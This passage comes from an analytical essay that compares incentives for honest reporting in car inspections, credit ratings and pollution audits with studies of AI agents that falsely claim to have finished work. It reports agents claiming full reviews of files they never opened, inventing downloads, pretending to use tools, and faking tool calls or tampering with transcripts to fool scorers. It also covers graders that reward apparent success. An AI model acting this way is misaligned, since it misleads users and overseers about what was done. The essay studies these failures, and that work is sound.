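Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot be certain the relationship is causal, because facilities were not located at random. The checks make competition the most likely explanation, but its estimated effect is small. Facilities would have failed about 39,000 more cars over the four years if they had had no competitors within 0.2 miles. Earlier studies, mostly of tests that are easier to manipulate, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Nearby rivals therefore probably account for only part of the leniency. The 0.2-mile measure also misses customers who drive further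 for an easier test.

Fixed prices made sellers more honest in Mimra and colleagues' laboratory market, where customers wanted proper work. Fixed prices do not guarantee honest car inspections in New York, because garages there keep customers by passing their cars. Garages in California are also lenient, although they set their own prices, so leniency does not depend on fixed prices.

### Credit ratings

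When a company borrows by issuing bonds, it pays credit rating agencies to assess how likely it is to repay. Investors use the ratings for free. The company wants a high rating because it can then borrow more cheaply, while investors lose money if the rating is too optimistic.

In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied what happened when a third agency, Fitch, grew large enough to challenge Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare industries.

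Fitch's two rivals gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more of the market. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine with stricter statistical controls. The effect was stronger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. In one estimate, when Fitch had a low share of the industry, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer "investment grade". The ratio fell to 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

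Becker and Milbourn prefer the explanation that Klein and Leffler's theory suggests, which is that competition reduces the future profits an agency can expect, so it has less reason to protect its reputation. Investors also may not find out for years that a rating was too generous, because many bonds have ten or even twenty years to run when agencies first rate them.

They contrast this with stock analysts, for whom other researchers found that competition had positive effects. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and analysts make short-term predictions that soon prove right or wrong. If these differences explain the different results, competition should work better for AI agents when the person who relies on the completion report also chooses the agent and quickly learns whether the report was true.

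In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding on ratings. They also used Fitch's market share but allowed for unobserved differences between industries. They found no relation between that share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings.

Evidence on whether competition inflates ratings of governments' debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, finds that Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings. The evidence that competition produces favourable reports is therefore weaker for credit ratings than for emissions tests.

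### Changing who chooses the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers could change the market and measure which reports were false. The state requires highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, although a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory, cost around 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) infer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. An auditor who reports a measurement that nobody took makes much the same kind of false claim as an AI agent that says it read a file it never opened.

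Auditors already risked losing their licence if they filed inaccurate reports, but this did little to deter them. They reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but independent engineers took their own measurements and found that only 41% did. The auditors' figures were also suspiciously similar, with 73% of them between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' measurements.

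The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them and required each to use an auditor assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

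Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that factories met the limit in about 29% of readings across all pollutants. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the improvement.

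Factories under the new system also polluted less, and the reduction came mostly from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues think this was because factories expected regulators to receive more accurate reports.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depended on one another. For instance, checks would have been less effective if factories could still rehire lenient auditors, and higher pay would have achieved little without checks.

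The trial is strong evidence that reports become more truthful when their subject no longer chooses or pays the reporter and someone else checks the work. It is not evidence against competition in general, because auditors under the new system no longer competed for the factories' approval but competed with one another on accuracy in the second year.

### Who is pleased and who is harmed

Unlike a car owner who wants a pass, a company that orders a review of its own software loses from a false report, because it has paid for work that is unfinished. If the company could tell which reports were false, the same threat of losing customers that made Californian inspectors lenient would push AI developers towards honesty.

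But if the company rarely detects false reports, it may reward agents for claiming success, much as drivers reward garages for passing their cars at inspection. Better checking could solve that problem.

Competition would not reward honest reporting if the user has no interest in the truth. This can happen when the user benefits from a favourable report and somebody else is harmed if it is false.

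| Report | Who chooses the reporter | What they want | Who bears the cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions test | The car owner | A pass | People who breathe the air |
| Credit rating | The company that issues the bonds | A high rating | Investors |
| Pollution audit in Gujarat, old system | The factory | A reading below the limit | People exposed to the pollution |
| AI agent's report to someone who needs the work | The user | Finished work | The user |
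| AI agent's report to someone judged on tasks closed | The user | A closed task | Colleagues, customers or the employer |

Suppose a support worker must close 20 customer requests a week and can choose between two AI agents. Both solve 16, but one reports that it solved all 20, while the other says it could not solve the remaining four. The worker can meet the target with the first agent, though four customers will have to complain again later, perhaps to somebody else. Using the second agent means dealing with four difficult requests or missing the target. The worker will probably prefer the first agent, and making it easier to switch between agents would only help that agent's developer win more customers.

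The developer benefits from false reports whether or not the worker knows they are false. A driver may well suspect that an old car should have failed, but the support worker may believe the agent and have no reason to check.

Unlike the people who breathe a car's fumes, the employer can change the worker's incentives. It could send reopened requests back to the same worker and count them against the target. It could also borrow from the Gujarat trial by choosing the agent itself and having someone else check a random sample of closed requests.

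An outside client has less control when a consultancy uses an AI agent to prepare its report, because the consultancy chooses the agent and may collect its fee before anyone discovers that part of the analysis is missing. Competition between AI developers would then reward honesty only if the consultancy also expected to suffer for the false report, for example by losing the client.

Inspectors did not help the Californian cars under warranty to pass, probably because failing cost their owners little. This suggests another remedy, which is for employers to stop counting honestly reported failures against their staff. Staff would then have less reason to prefer an agent that never admits a failure.

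## How often AI agents report work they did not do

Researchers can check an AI agent's report against the log of what it did. Smyth and colleagues did this in OverclaimBench, the set of tests that includes the payments-service review. Other researchers have given agents impossible tasks to see whether they admit failure, or have searched real conversations for complaints about false reports. This evidence shows how much a buyer could learn about which agents to trust, but not whether buyers punish agents for misreporting.

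### Jobs that agents could have finished

OverclaimBench gives agents five jobs, each ending in a one-page brief. Three involve code: the payments-service review, a security audit of a billing service and a check of a company's cloud infrastructure settings. The other two are planning a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents and vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. All five jobs were feasible, since the commercial models could handle each job's files at once and nobody disabled the agents' tools. The prompt asked agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

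The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each job. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

The test for whether an agent opened a file is lenient. It counts a file as opened if the agent saw one distinctive line, even if only in keyword search results. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). A stricter test would have found more unfinished reviews, because agents saw every line in only 19.3% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs that counted as opening every file, the agent saw less than half of the lines.

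For each of the 774 incomplete runs, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) compared the agent's report with a list of the files the agent had not opened. The agent falsely claimed a full review in 52.8% of these runs, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. If both false claims and silence count as misleading, the report was misleading in 80.4% of the runs.

The judge assessed each run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed a full review or just failed to mention the gap, so the combined figure for the two is more reliable than the separate figures. Repeating the assessments cannot reveal a consistent bias, and the judge was a Claude model assessing other Claude models as well as their competitors.

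Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Given 240 proofs to review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one and reported that it had read them all in full. On the same job, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

The table shows what happened in each model's runs. The last column gives the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user.

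| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review | Misleading, if incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
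| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

The agent had opened every file in 37% of the 988 runs in which it admitted no gap in its work (the other 152 runs included an admission). A buyer who has only the report can use this share to judge how likely such work is to be complete. The share was 54% for Claude Fable 5 and 20% for GPT-5.6-terra, and it was below half for eight of the twelve models.

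Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that left files unopened without mentioning it missed 42%.

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, at 77%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. These agents' users at least knew the review was incomplete. But a buyer who compared agents only by the number of problems they found would rank the honest ones last.

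These rates do not describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Telling agents how to work

Some agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which are other AI agents they direct. In a second experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them from using any in the other half.

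Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the number that misled the user from 276 to 183. The number in which the agent admitted the gap fell proportionally more, from 66 to 12. The main agent may admit fewer gaps because it does not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

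The instruction to work alone may also have had an effect. In the main test, Claude Opus 5 never used subagents and opened every file in 39 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to do all of the work itself, it opened every file in 72. The three GPT-5.6 models also used no subagents in the main test, and each finished 7 to 17 more runs with this instruction. The experiment was not designed for this comparison, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large change for Opus 5. Buyers may get more complete work just by telling an agent to do all of it.

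### Jobs that agents could not finish

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made tasks impossible and looked for agents that hid their failure. They named this behaviour after employees who conceal bad news from their superiors. To define it, they use a function Φ that equals 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent achieved the goal *g*, and 0 if it does not. Upward deception occurs when

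Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

where *R* is the agent's final report and *τ* is the full record of its actions. In other words, the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. Like the definition of a false completion report, this one does not depend on intent.

The researchers gave 200 tasks to agents based on 11 models and blocked them in five ways. The table shows how often agents concealed the problem.

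| How the researchers blocked the task | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled the tools for reading a file | 63% | 28%, 98% |
| Supplied a file without the necessary information | 76% | 55%, 90% |
| Made the file unreadable but left a similar one beside it | 54% | 3%, 90% |
| Asked for a download without providing a download tool | 72% | 30%, 98% |
| Asked for a document that does not exist | 61% | 0%, 83% |

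When asked to download a document that did not exist, agents made up a file and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases. This count excludes files that contained any hint that they were artificial. GPT-5's rate was 0% because it consistently labelled its invented files as synthetic, but it concealed 63% of failures when it could not read a file.

Many of the original tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one of several options. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three models that had concealed many failures, the average share of unreported failures fell from 90% to 58%. A company that builds an agent into its own software often needs answers in a fixed format, and may accidentally leave the agent no way to report failure. Adding an option such as "could not complete" might help, although the researchers did not test this.

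Guo and colleagues also told agents not to guess and to report anything unusual, which reduced concealment from an average of 75% to 35%. They describe the reductions as limited because much of the behaviour remained. But a buyer can easily add such an instruction, and it more than halved the average rate of concealment. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates probably do not apply to current agents.

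### Complaints in real coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use in 1,639 software projects. An AI model searched the conversations for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. After a second check for evidence, 16,118 episodes remained. Two experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

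In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent would report that a deployment had succeeded, and the next message would show that it had failed. That works out to about 3,600 episodes of misreporting, or roughly one for every six sessions.

This figure is a share of complaints, not of completion reports. The researchers could count a false report only if the developer noticed it and objected in the conversation, so they missed cases where the developer believed the report or quietly fixed the problem. The study therefore mostly covers false reports that developers discover quickly, such as a claim that a broken program works. It would rarely include a false claim to have read 221 files.

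Agents seldom corrected even the visible problems on their own. The conversations show a resolution for only 9% of episodes of all kinds. In 3% of those resolved episodes the agent fixed the problem unprompted, and in 91% it did so after the developer objected.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent, but misreported work made up a growing share of them. That share rose in both code-editor and command-line sessions, but the increase is statistically significant only when the two are pooled. Part of the increase may be due to the growing proportion of command-line sessions, where misreporting made up 27% of problems, compared with 20% in code editors.

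False reports can also make up a growing share of complaints without becoming more common. If 20 of 100 complaints concern false reports in one month and 15 of 60 do a year later, the share has risen from 20% to 25%, but the number of such complaints has fallen. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Competition could have a similar effect if buyers also notice faulty code more easily than false reports, but the trend is too uncertain to be good evidence of this.

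Buyers cannot use these records to tell which agents are more honest. Most of the logs do not record which model the developer used, and in the rest, Claude models produced 95% of the responses that the researchers could attribute to a model.

### What developers publish

Developers usually release a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It includes a score for "false completion claims", which are claims that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. An AI investigator put each model through about 2,900 simulated sessions, and an AI judge rated the model's behaviour from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 generally did as well as or better than recent Claude models on this and similar measures. It warns that the scores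 depend on the choice of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models.

In another test, Anthropic asked each model to summarise logs of coding work with obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass, and counted the summaries that did not disclose the failures. According to Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed the card, Fable 5 did not disclose them in 4.6% of its summaries, compared with 65.2% for an older model, Sonnet 4.6.

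In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled users in 75% of its incomplete file reviews, far above the 4.6% figure from Anthropic's test. Differences between the tasks may explain the gap. In Anthropic's test, the failures were visible in a fairly short log and the user asked directly what had happened, while an agent doing a long file review has to keep track of what it has not opened. A buyer who relied on the 4.6% figure would greatly underestimate how often Fable 5 misleads users about incomplete file reviews.

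Anthropic also tested whether models would disclose that they had seen answers they were not supposed to see. All the Claude models were less likely to mention using this information when the instructions described using it as cheating, so buyers who condemn a shortcut may be less likely to learn that an agent took it. Even when the instructions explicitly asked for disclosure, Mythos 5 did not disclose in about a quarter of cases.

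OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents completed work about 30% less often than the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last reply. This is only moderate evidence of an improvement, because OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance and did not adjust for the number of behaviours it tested. The estimate also covers only chat, not long jobs with tools.

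OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the typical, mostly minor faults of GPT-5.6 Sol in coding work inside the company. In one case, the model updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, but the program had only assigned the known answer. OpenAI advises users to supervise the model's coding work, particularly on long jobs.

In OpenAI's tests with unreliable tools, the model often wrote in its reasoning that a tool was unavailable, and sometimes that it planned to disclose this. Its final response could still present unverified work as completed, so a developer that monitored only the reasoning would miss these false reports.

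A buyer cannot use the two cards to compare the honesty of the companies' agents. Anthropic rates false completion claims on its own scale and mainly compares the results with earlier Claude models, while OpenAI estimates a percentage change from its own previous model.

The system cards for later models do not settle the matter. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false. This matters to buyers who get their agent from a firm that adapts Anthropic's model, since that firm writes the instructions. However, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's overall audit of behaviour, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the card. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures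 in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Capability and honesty

More capable agents leave less work undone, so they have less to misreport. In OverclaimBench, Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 25%. Fable 5 therefore misled users in 40% of all its runs, compared with 62% for Sonnet 5. Buyers who choose agents for their capability may also get fewer misleading reports.

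That benefit applies only when the agent finishes the job. Among incomplete reviews, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on honesty within either the Claude or the GPT family. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Yet Opus 5 misled users in a smaller share of its incomplete reviews (59% against 75%), though the difference could be due to chance.

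Anthropic gave models 500 prompts that asked them to use a tool they did not have, such as one for running code. Mythos 5 pretended to have used the tool 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. The same tendency helped it answer more factual questions correctly, so a developer that competes on correct answers could unintentionally make false reports more common.

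Training aimed directly at honesty has not solved the problem either. Smyth and colleagues note that after an earlier OpenAI model, o3, made false claims about its actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. OpenAI reported that this reduced the problem, but the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

### How far a ranking can be trusted

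Models in OverclaimBench differ enough to matter to a buyer, but their ranking depends on whether the buyer counts only explicit false claims or also counts omissions. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of explicit false claims, at 8% of its runs. In another 54%, it failed to mention the work it had not done, so it ranks in the middle when both are counted.

The models' honesty ranking can also change on the same five jobs. Claude Opus 5 was the most honest of the three Claude models in the main test, but when the researchers prohibited subagents, it misled users in 75% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 65% for Fable 5 and 61% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's rate is imprecise because only 28 of its reviews were incomplete in that condition.

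Models' rankings carry over better between similar tasks than between different ones. Guo and colleagues found that models that concealed failures when they could not read a file also tended to do so when the file lacked the necessary information, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The correlation between the two download tasks was 0.75. The correlation between the task with a similar file nearby and the task without a download tool was −0.19, which is indistinguishable from no relationship in a sample of 11 models. Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest rate on the task with a similar file nearby, at 3%, and tied for the highest on the task without a download tool, at 98%.

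The company that hosts a model may also affect how many defects the model misses. When Smyth and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash through two hosting firms, it missed 61% of planted defects through one and 42% through the other.

A buyer would therefore do best to test agents on its own kind of work. To tell apart two agents that mislead users in 36% and 62% of jobs, as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 did, it would have to check about 55 jobs from each. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that orders hundreds of reviews could do this, but a small customer probably could not. The result may also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the one for GPT-5.6.

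Such a test also requires logs that the buyer can trust, so the agent must not be able to alter them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

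## Whether graders reward work that only looks complete

Smyth and colleagues suggested that agents may misreport their work because graders can't tell a finished job from a convincing account of one. Developers use graders' scores to train models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common, and to choose which of several candidate versions to release. Buyers then read rankings built from similar scores.

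An error that graders share affects developers much as a preference among buyers would. In a made-up example, two agents each finish 80 of 100 jobs. One admits its 20 failures, while the other claims success every time. If graders believe half of the false claims, the honest agent scores 80 and the other scores 90. The honest agent would have to finish 10 of the 20 jobs it failed to match that score. Its developer would face this pressure even if every customer disliked false reports.

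### False success in service and app tasks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents that fail a task claim to have completed it, which the paper calls false success. The first dataset contains 9,876 runs in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customers' requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program checked the final state of the company's database to decide whether each run had succeeded, regardless of what the agent said.

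The agents failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A human reviewer agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

In the second set, coding agents attempted tasks in apps for email, shopping and payments. They recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. This set contains only failed runs, 1,879 in total.

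| Tasks | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

The figure for personal apps is a poor guide to current agents because the models date from 2024 or earlier and Advani left out agents that stopped without recording a result. In the customer-service tasks, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model often reasoned at length that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

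In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could also check the result. The low rate of false success there suggests that agents misreport less when the customer can see what happened. But this is the only set of tasks with such a customer, it contains just 15 false successes, and fixing a phone connection differs from booking a flight in many other ways. Some of Advani's search phrases, such as those about refunds and reservations, also fit airline and retail tasks better than telecom tasks. That probably does not explain the whole gap, because the telecom rate would be only 21% even if every unclear case were a false success.

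Even if the difference arose because customers could check the work, the agents may not have been more honest. A customer who says the phone still doesn't work tells the agent that it has failed, which makes an accurate report easier to write. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check.

### What AI judges go by

Developers often use another AI model as the grader because paying people to read thousands of transcripts is slow and expensive. Advani tested whether five such graders, each tried with five sets of instructions, could tell false successes from real ones.

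Advani scored the judges by AUROC, which is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full specification of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken.

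Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes and honest failures. The agent failed in both cases, so an accurate judge would score them about the same, but the judges gave the honest failure the worse score in roughly 70% to 82% of pairs.

The honest agents might also have done worse work, but a small experiment suggests that wording alone matters. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages in which agents had admitted failure, turning them into confident claims of success and leaving the agents' actions unchanged. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. If a developer used these judges in training, an agent could raise its score just by claiming success.

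The judges' results on the app tasks are harder to interpret because the judges saw only failed runs. Advani treats their best AUROC, 0.54, as another failure, but a judge that correctly rejected every run with equal confidence would score 0.5.

Simple classifiers did much better. These small statistical programs learn from labelled examples which words or sequences of actions tend to accompany false success. On tasks they had not seen in training, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 in customer service and 0.95 in the app tasks. Advani had selected the customer-service false successes by their wording, which may have helped a program that counts words. The app result does not have this problem, because the labels came from the agents' recorded status and the classifier used only their actions.

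If a company had people review the 10% of customer-service runs that looked most suspicious, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. Classifiers also transfer badly. Their AUROC fell to 0.70 or less when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 new examples of each kind brought the simplest classifier back to about 0.8. A classifier recognises typical signs of false success without checking the work, so an agent trained against it might just learn to avoid those signs.

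### Choosing which version to release

In *GAUGE* (2026), Bodhwani, Tran and Wei of Amazon studied how graders affect the choice between agents. They describe a common procedure in which AI models play customers, an AI judge scores the conversations, and the developer releases the highest-scoring version. They compared this procedure with database checks for 25 agents, built from 14 models, on airline and retail tasks like Advani's.

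Overall, the judge ranked the agents well, with a correlation of 0.94 between its ranking and the ranking by actual success. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations. Its AUROC was 0.73. This judge was given the agent's actions and the customer's goal, and was told to give the most weight to whether the agent solved the task and followed company policy. A second judge, which was given only the conversation and rated how satisfying it was, had an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as chance.

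These results are compatible with Advani's. Bodhwani and colleagues counted every failure, including those the agent admitted, which are easy for a judge to spot. Advani's test, which compared false successes with real ones, excluded admitted failures. Bodhwani and colleagues also used newer judges.

The judge was much less reliable when agents were nearly equal. Among pairs whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it picked the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for pairs that were far apart. Developers choosing between two versions of a product, or buyers choosing between leading agents, will often face close comparisons.

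Averaging the scores of four judges from Anthropic and OpenAI did not help. The average was also wrong on 31% of close pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Buyers who consult several rankings may therefore get less independent advice than they expect. However, compared with an OpenAI judge, a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

### What people reward

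Human graders make similar mistakes. Bodhwani and colleagues asked three people to rate 150 of the conversations without telling them whether the task had succeeded. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so the satisfying conversations were no more likely to have succeeded. The raters' willingness to return to the service was also almost unrelated to success. Of the versions that the researchers had deliberately weakened, the raters gave the highest rating to the one that had stopped in the middle of the task.

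The three raters were reading about somebody else's problem, whereas a real customer whose refund never arrives may change their mind about using the company again. But a company that asks for a rating as soon as the conversation ends will record the customer's opinion before that happens.

Training on human ratings can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an early experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people prefer. The researchers based the reward on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes also produce a public ranking. The researchers then gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems.

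After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The researchers had not asked the models for misleading answers. The models are now old, but the experiment shows how competing for votes could produce convincing errors when voters have little time to check.

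People's preference for agreement has a similar effect. The Decoder describes a study in *Science* by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues, in which 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. Users preferred the models that flattered them.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one OpenAI model that differed only in their instructions. The version told to put accuracy first gave correct answers 82% of the time when a user kept pushing for a wrong one, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions. Yet the 200 people who discussed policy questions with the four versions rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and with the version without special instructions at 4.41.

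But more flattery did not earn higher ratings. People rated the most agreeable version about the same as the ordinary one, although it was only 9% accurate under pressure. Naveed and Fain also caution that they measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, and that people may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement.

### Admitted failures and wrong answers

No published study appears to have asked buyers to rate an honest failure report and a false completion report on the same agent task. The closest evidence comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 people saw a series of 18 questions with an AI system's responses. Some responses were correct, some were false, and in most groups of participants, some said only that the system was unable to answer.

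People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, satisfaction was about 0.75 points lower for false answers than for correct ones, and refusals scored about 1.9 points below the average for both kinds of answer. People also rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare. When the system refused two questions in 18, a brief reason such as conflicting information raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Even with explanations, the system that refused twice had a slightly lower average rating than the one that never refused and gave false answers to half the questions.

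When a system admitted ignorance on some questions, people also rated its other answers as no more accurate than those from the system that never refused. In this experiment, honesty had a drawback and did not earn the system extra trust. This matters for competition because an honest agent's developer would hope that its admitted failures make buyers trust its claims of success.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because wrong answers had no consequences for the participants and the refusals contained no useful work. An agent that says it has read 100 of 221 files gives the buyer part of the job and a clear account of what remains, so buyers might mind this less than a refusal.

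People seem to judge false reports more harshly when they know about them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of agent failures. The users rated reports of actions the agent never took as both serious and hard to notice. Stopping before the task was finished scored only 2.35 out of 5 for seriousness, significantly lower than the other failures. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. The descriptions also told them what the agent had really done, which a grader who has only the agent's report would not know.

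### The argument that training favours apparent success

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that training has taught current models to seek the appearance of success. The argument draws mainly on extensive use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for long, difficult projects. Greenblatt reports that the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and listed what they had done without making clear what they had left out. They tended to skip the harder parts, especially where a reader would not immediately see whether the work was complete.

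In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model said it had kept the old versions to preserve compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had carried out the conversion, it said it had not.

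Greenblatt attributes this behaviour mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. If an agent attempts a difficult part and visibly fails, the grader lowers its score. If the agent leaves that part out and doesn't mention it, the grader may not notice. Over many training tasks, leaving out difficult parts would then score higher than trying them and failing.

Greenblatt found that having a second AI model review the work helps. But reviewers sometimes believed the first model's description of its work, even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it had used. Runs that cheated could look better to a reviewer while achieving less. Instructions and reviews tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one part of it and about 50% of another.

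This is one person's experience with unusually difficult work, and Greenblatt presents the cause as a best guess. Advani's results support one step of the argument by showing that some AI judges prefer false claims of success to admitted failure, but they do not show that any developer trained a model with such judges.

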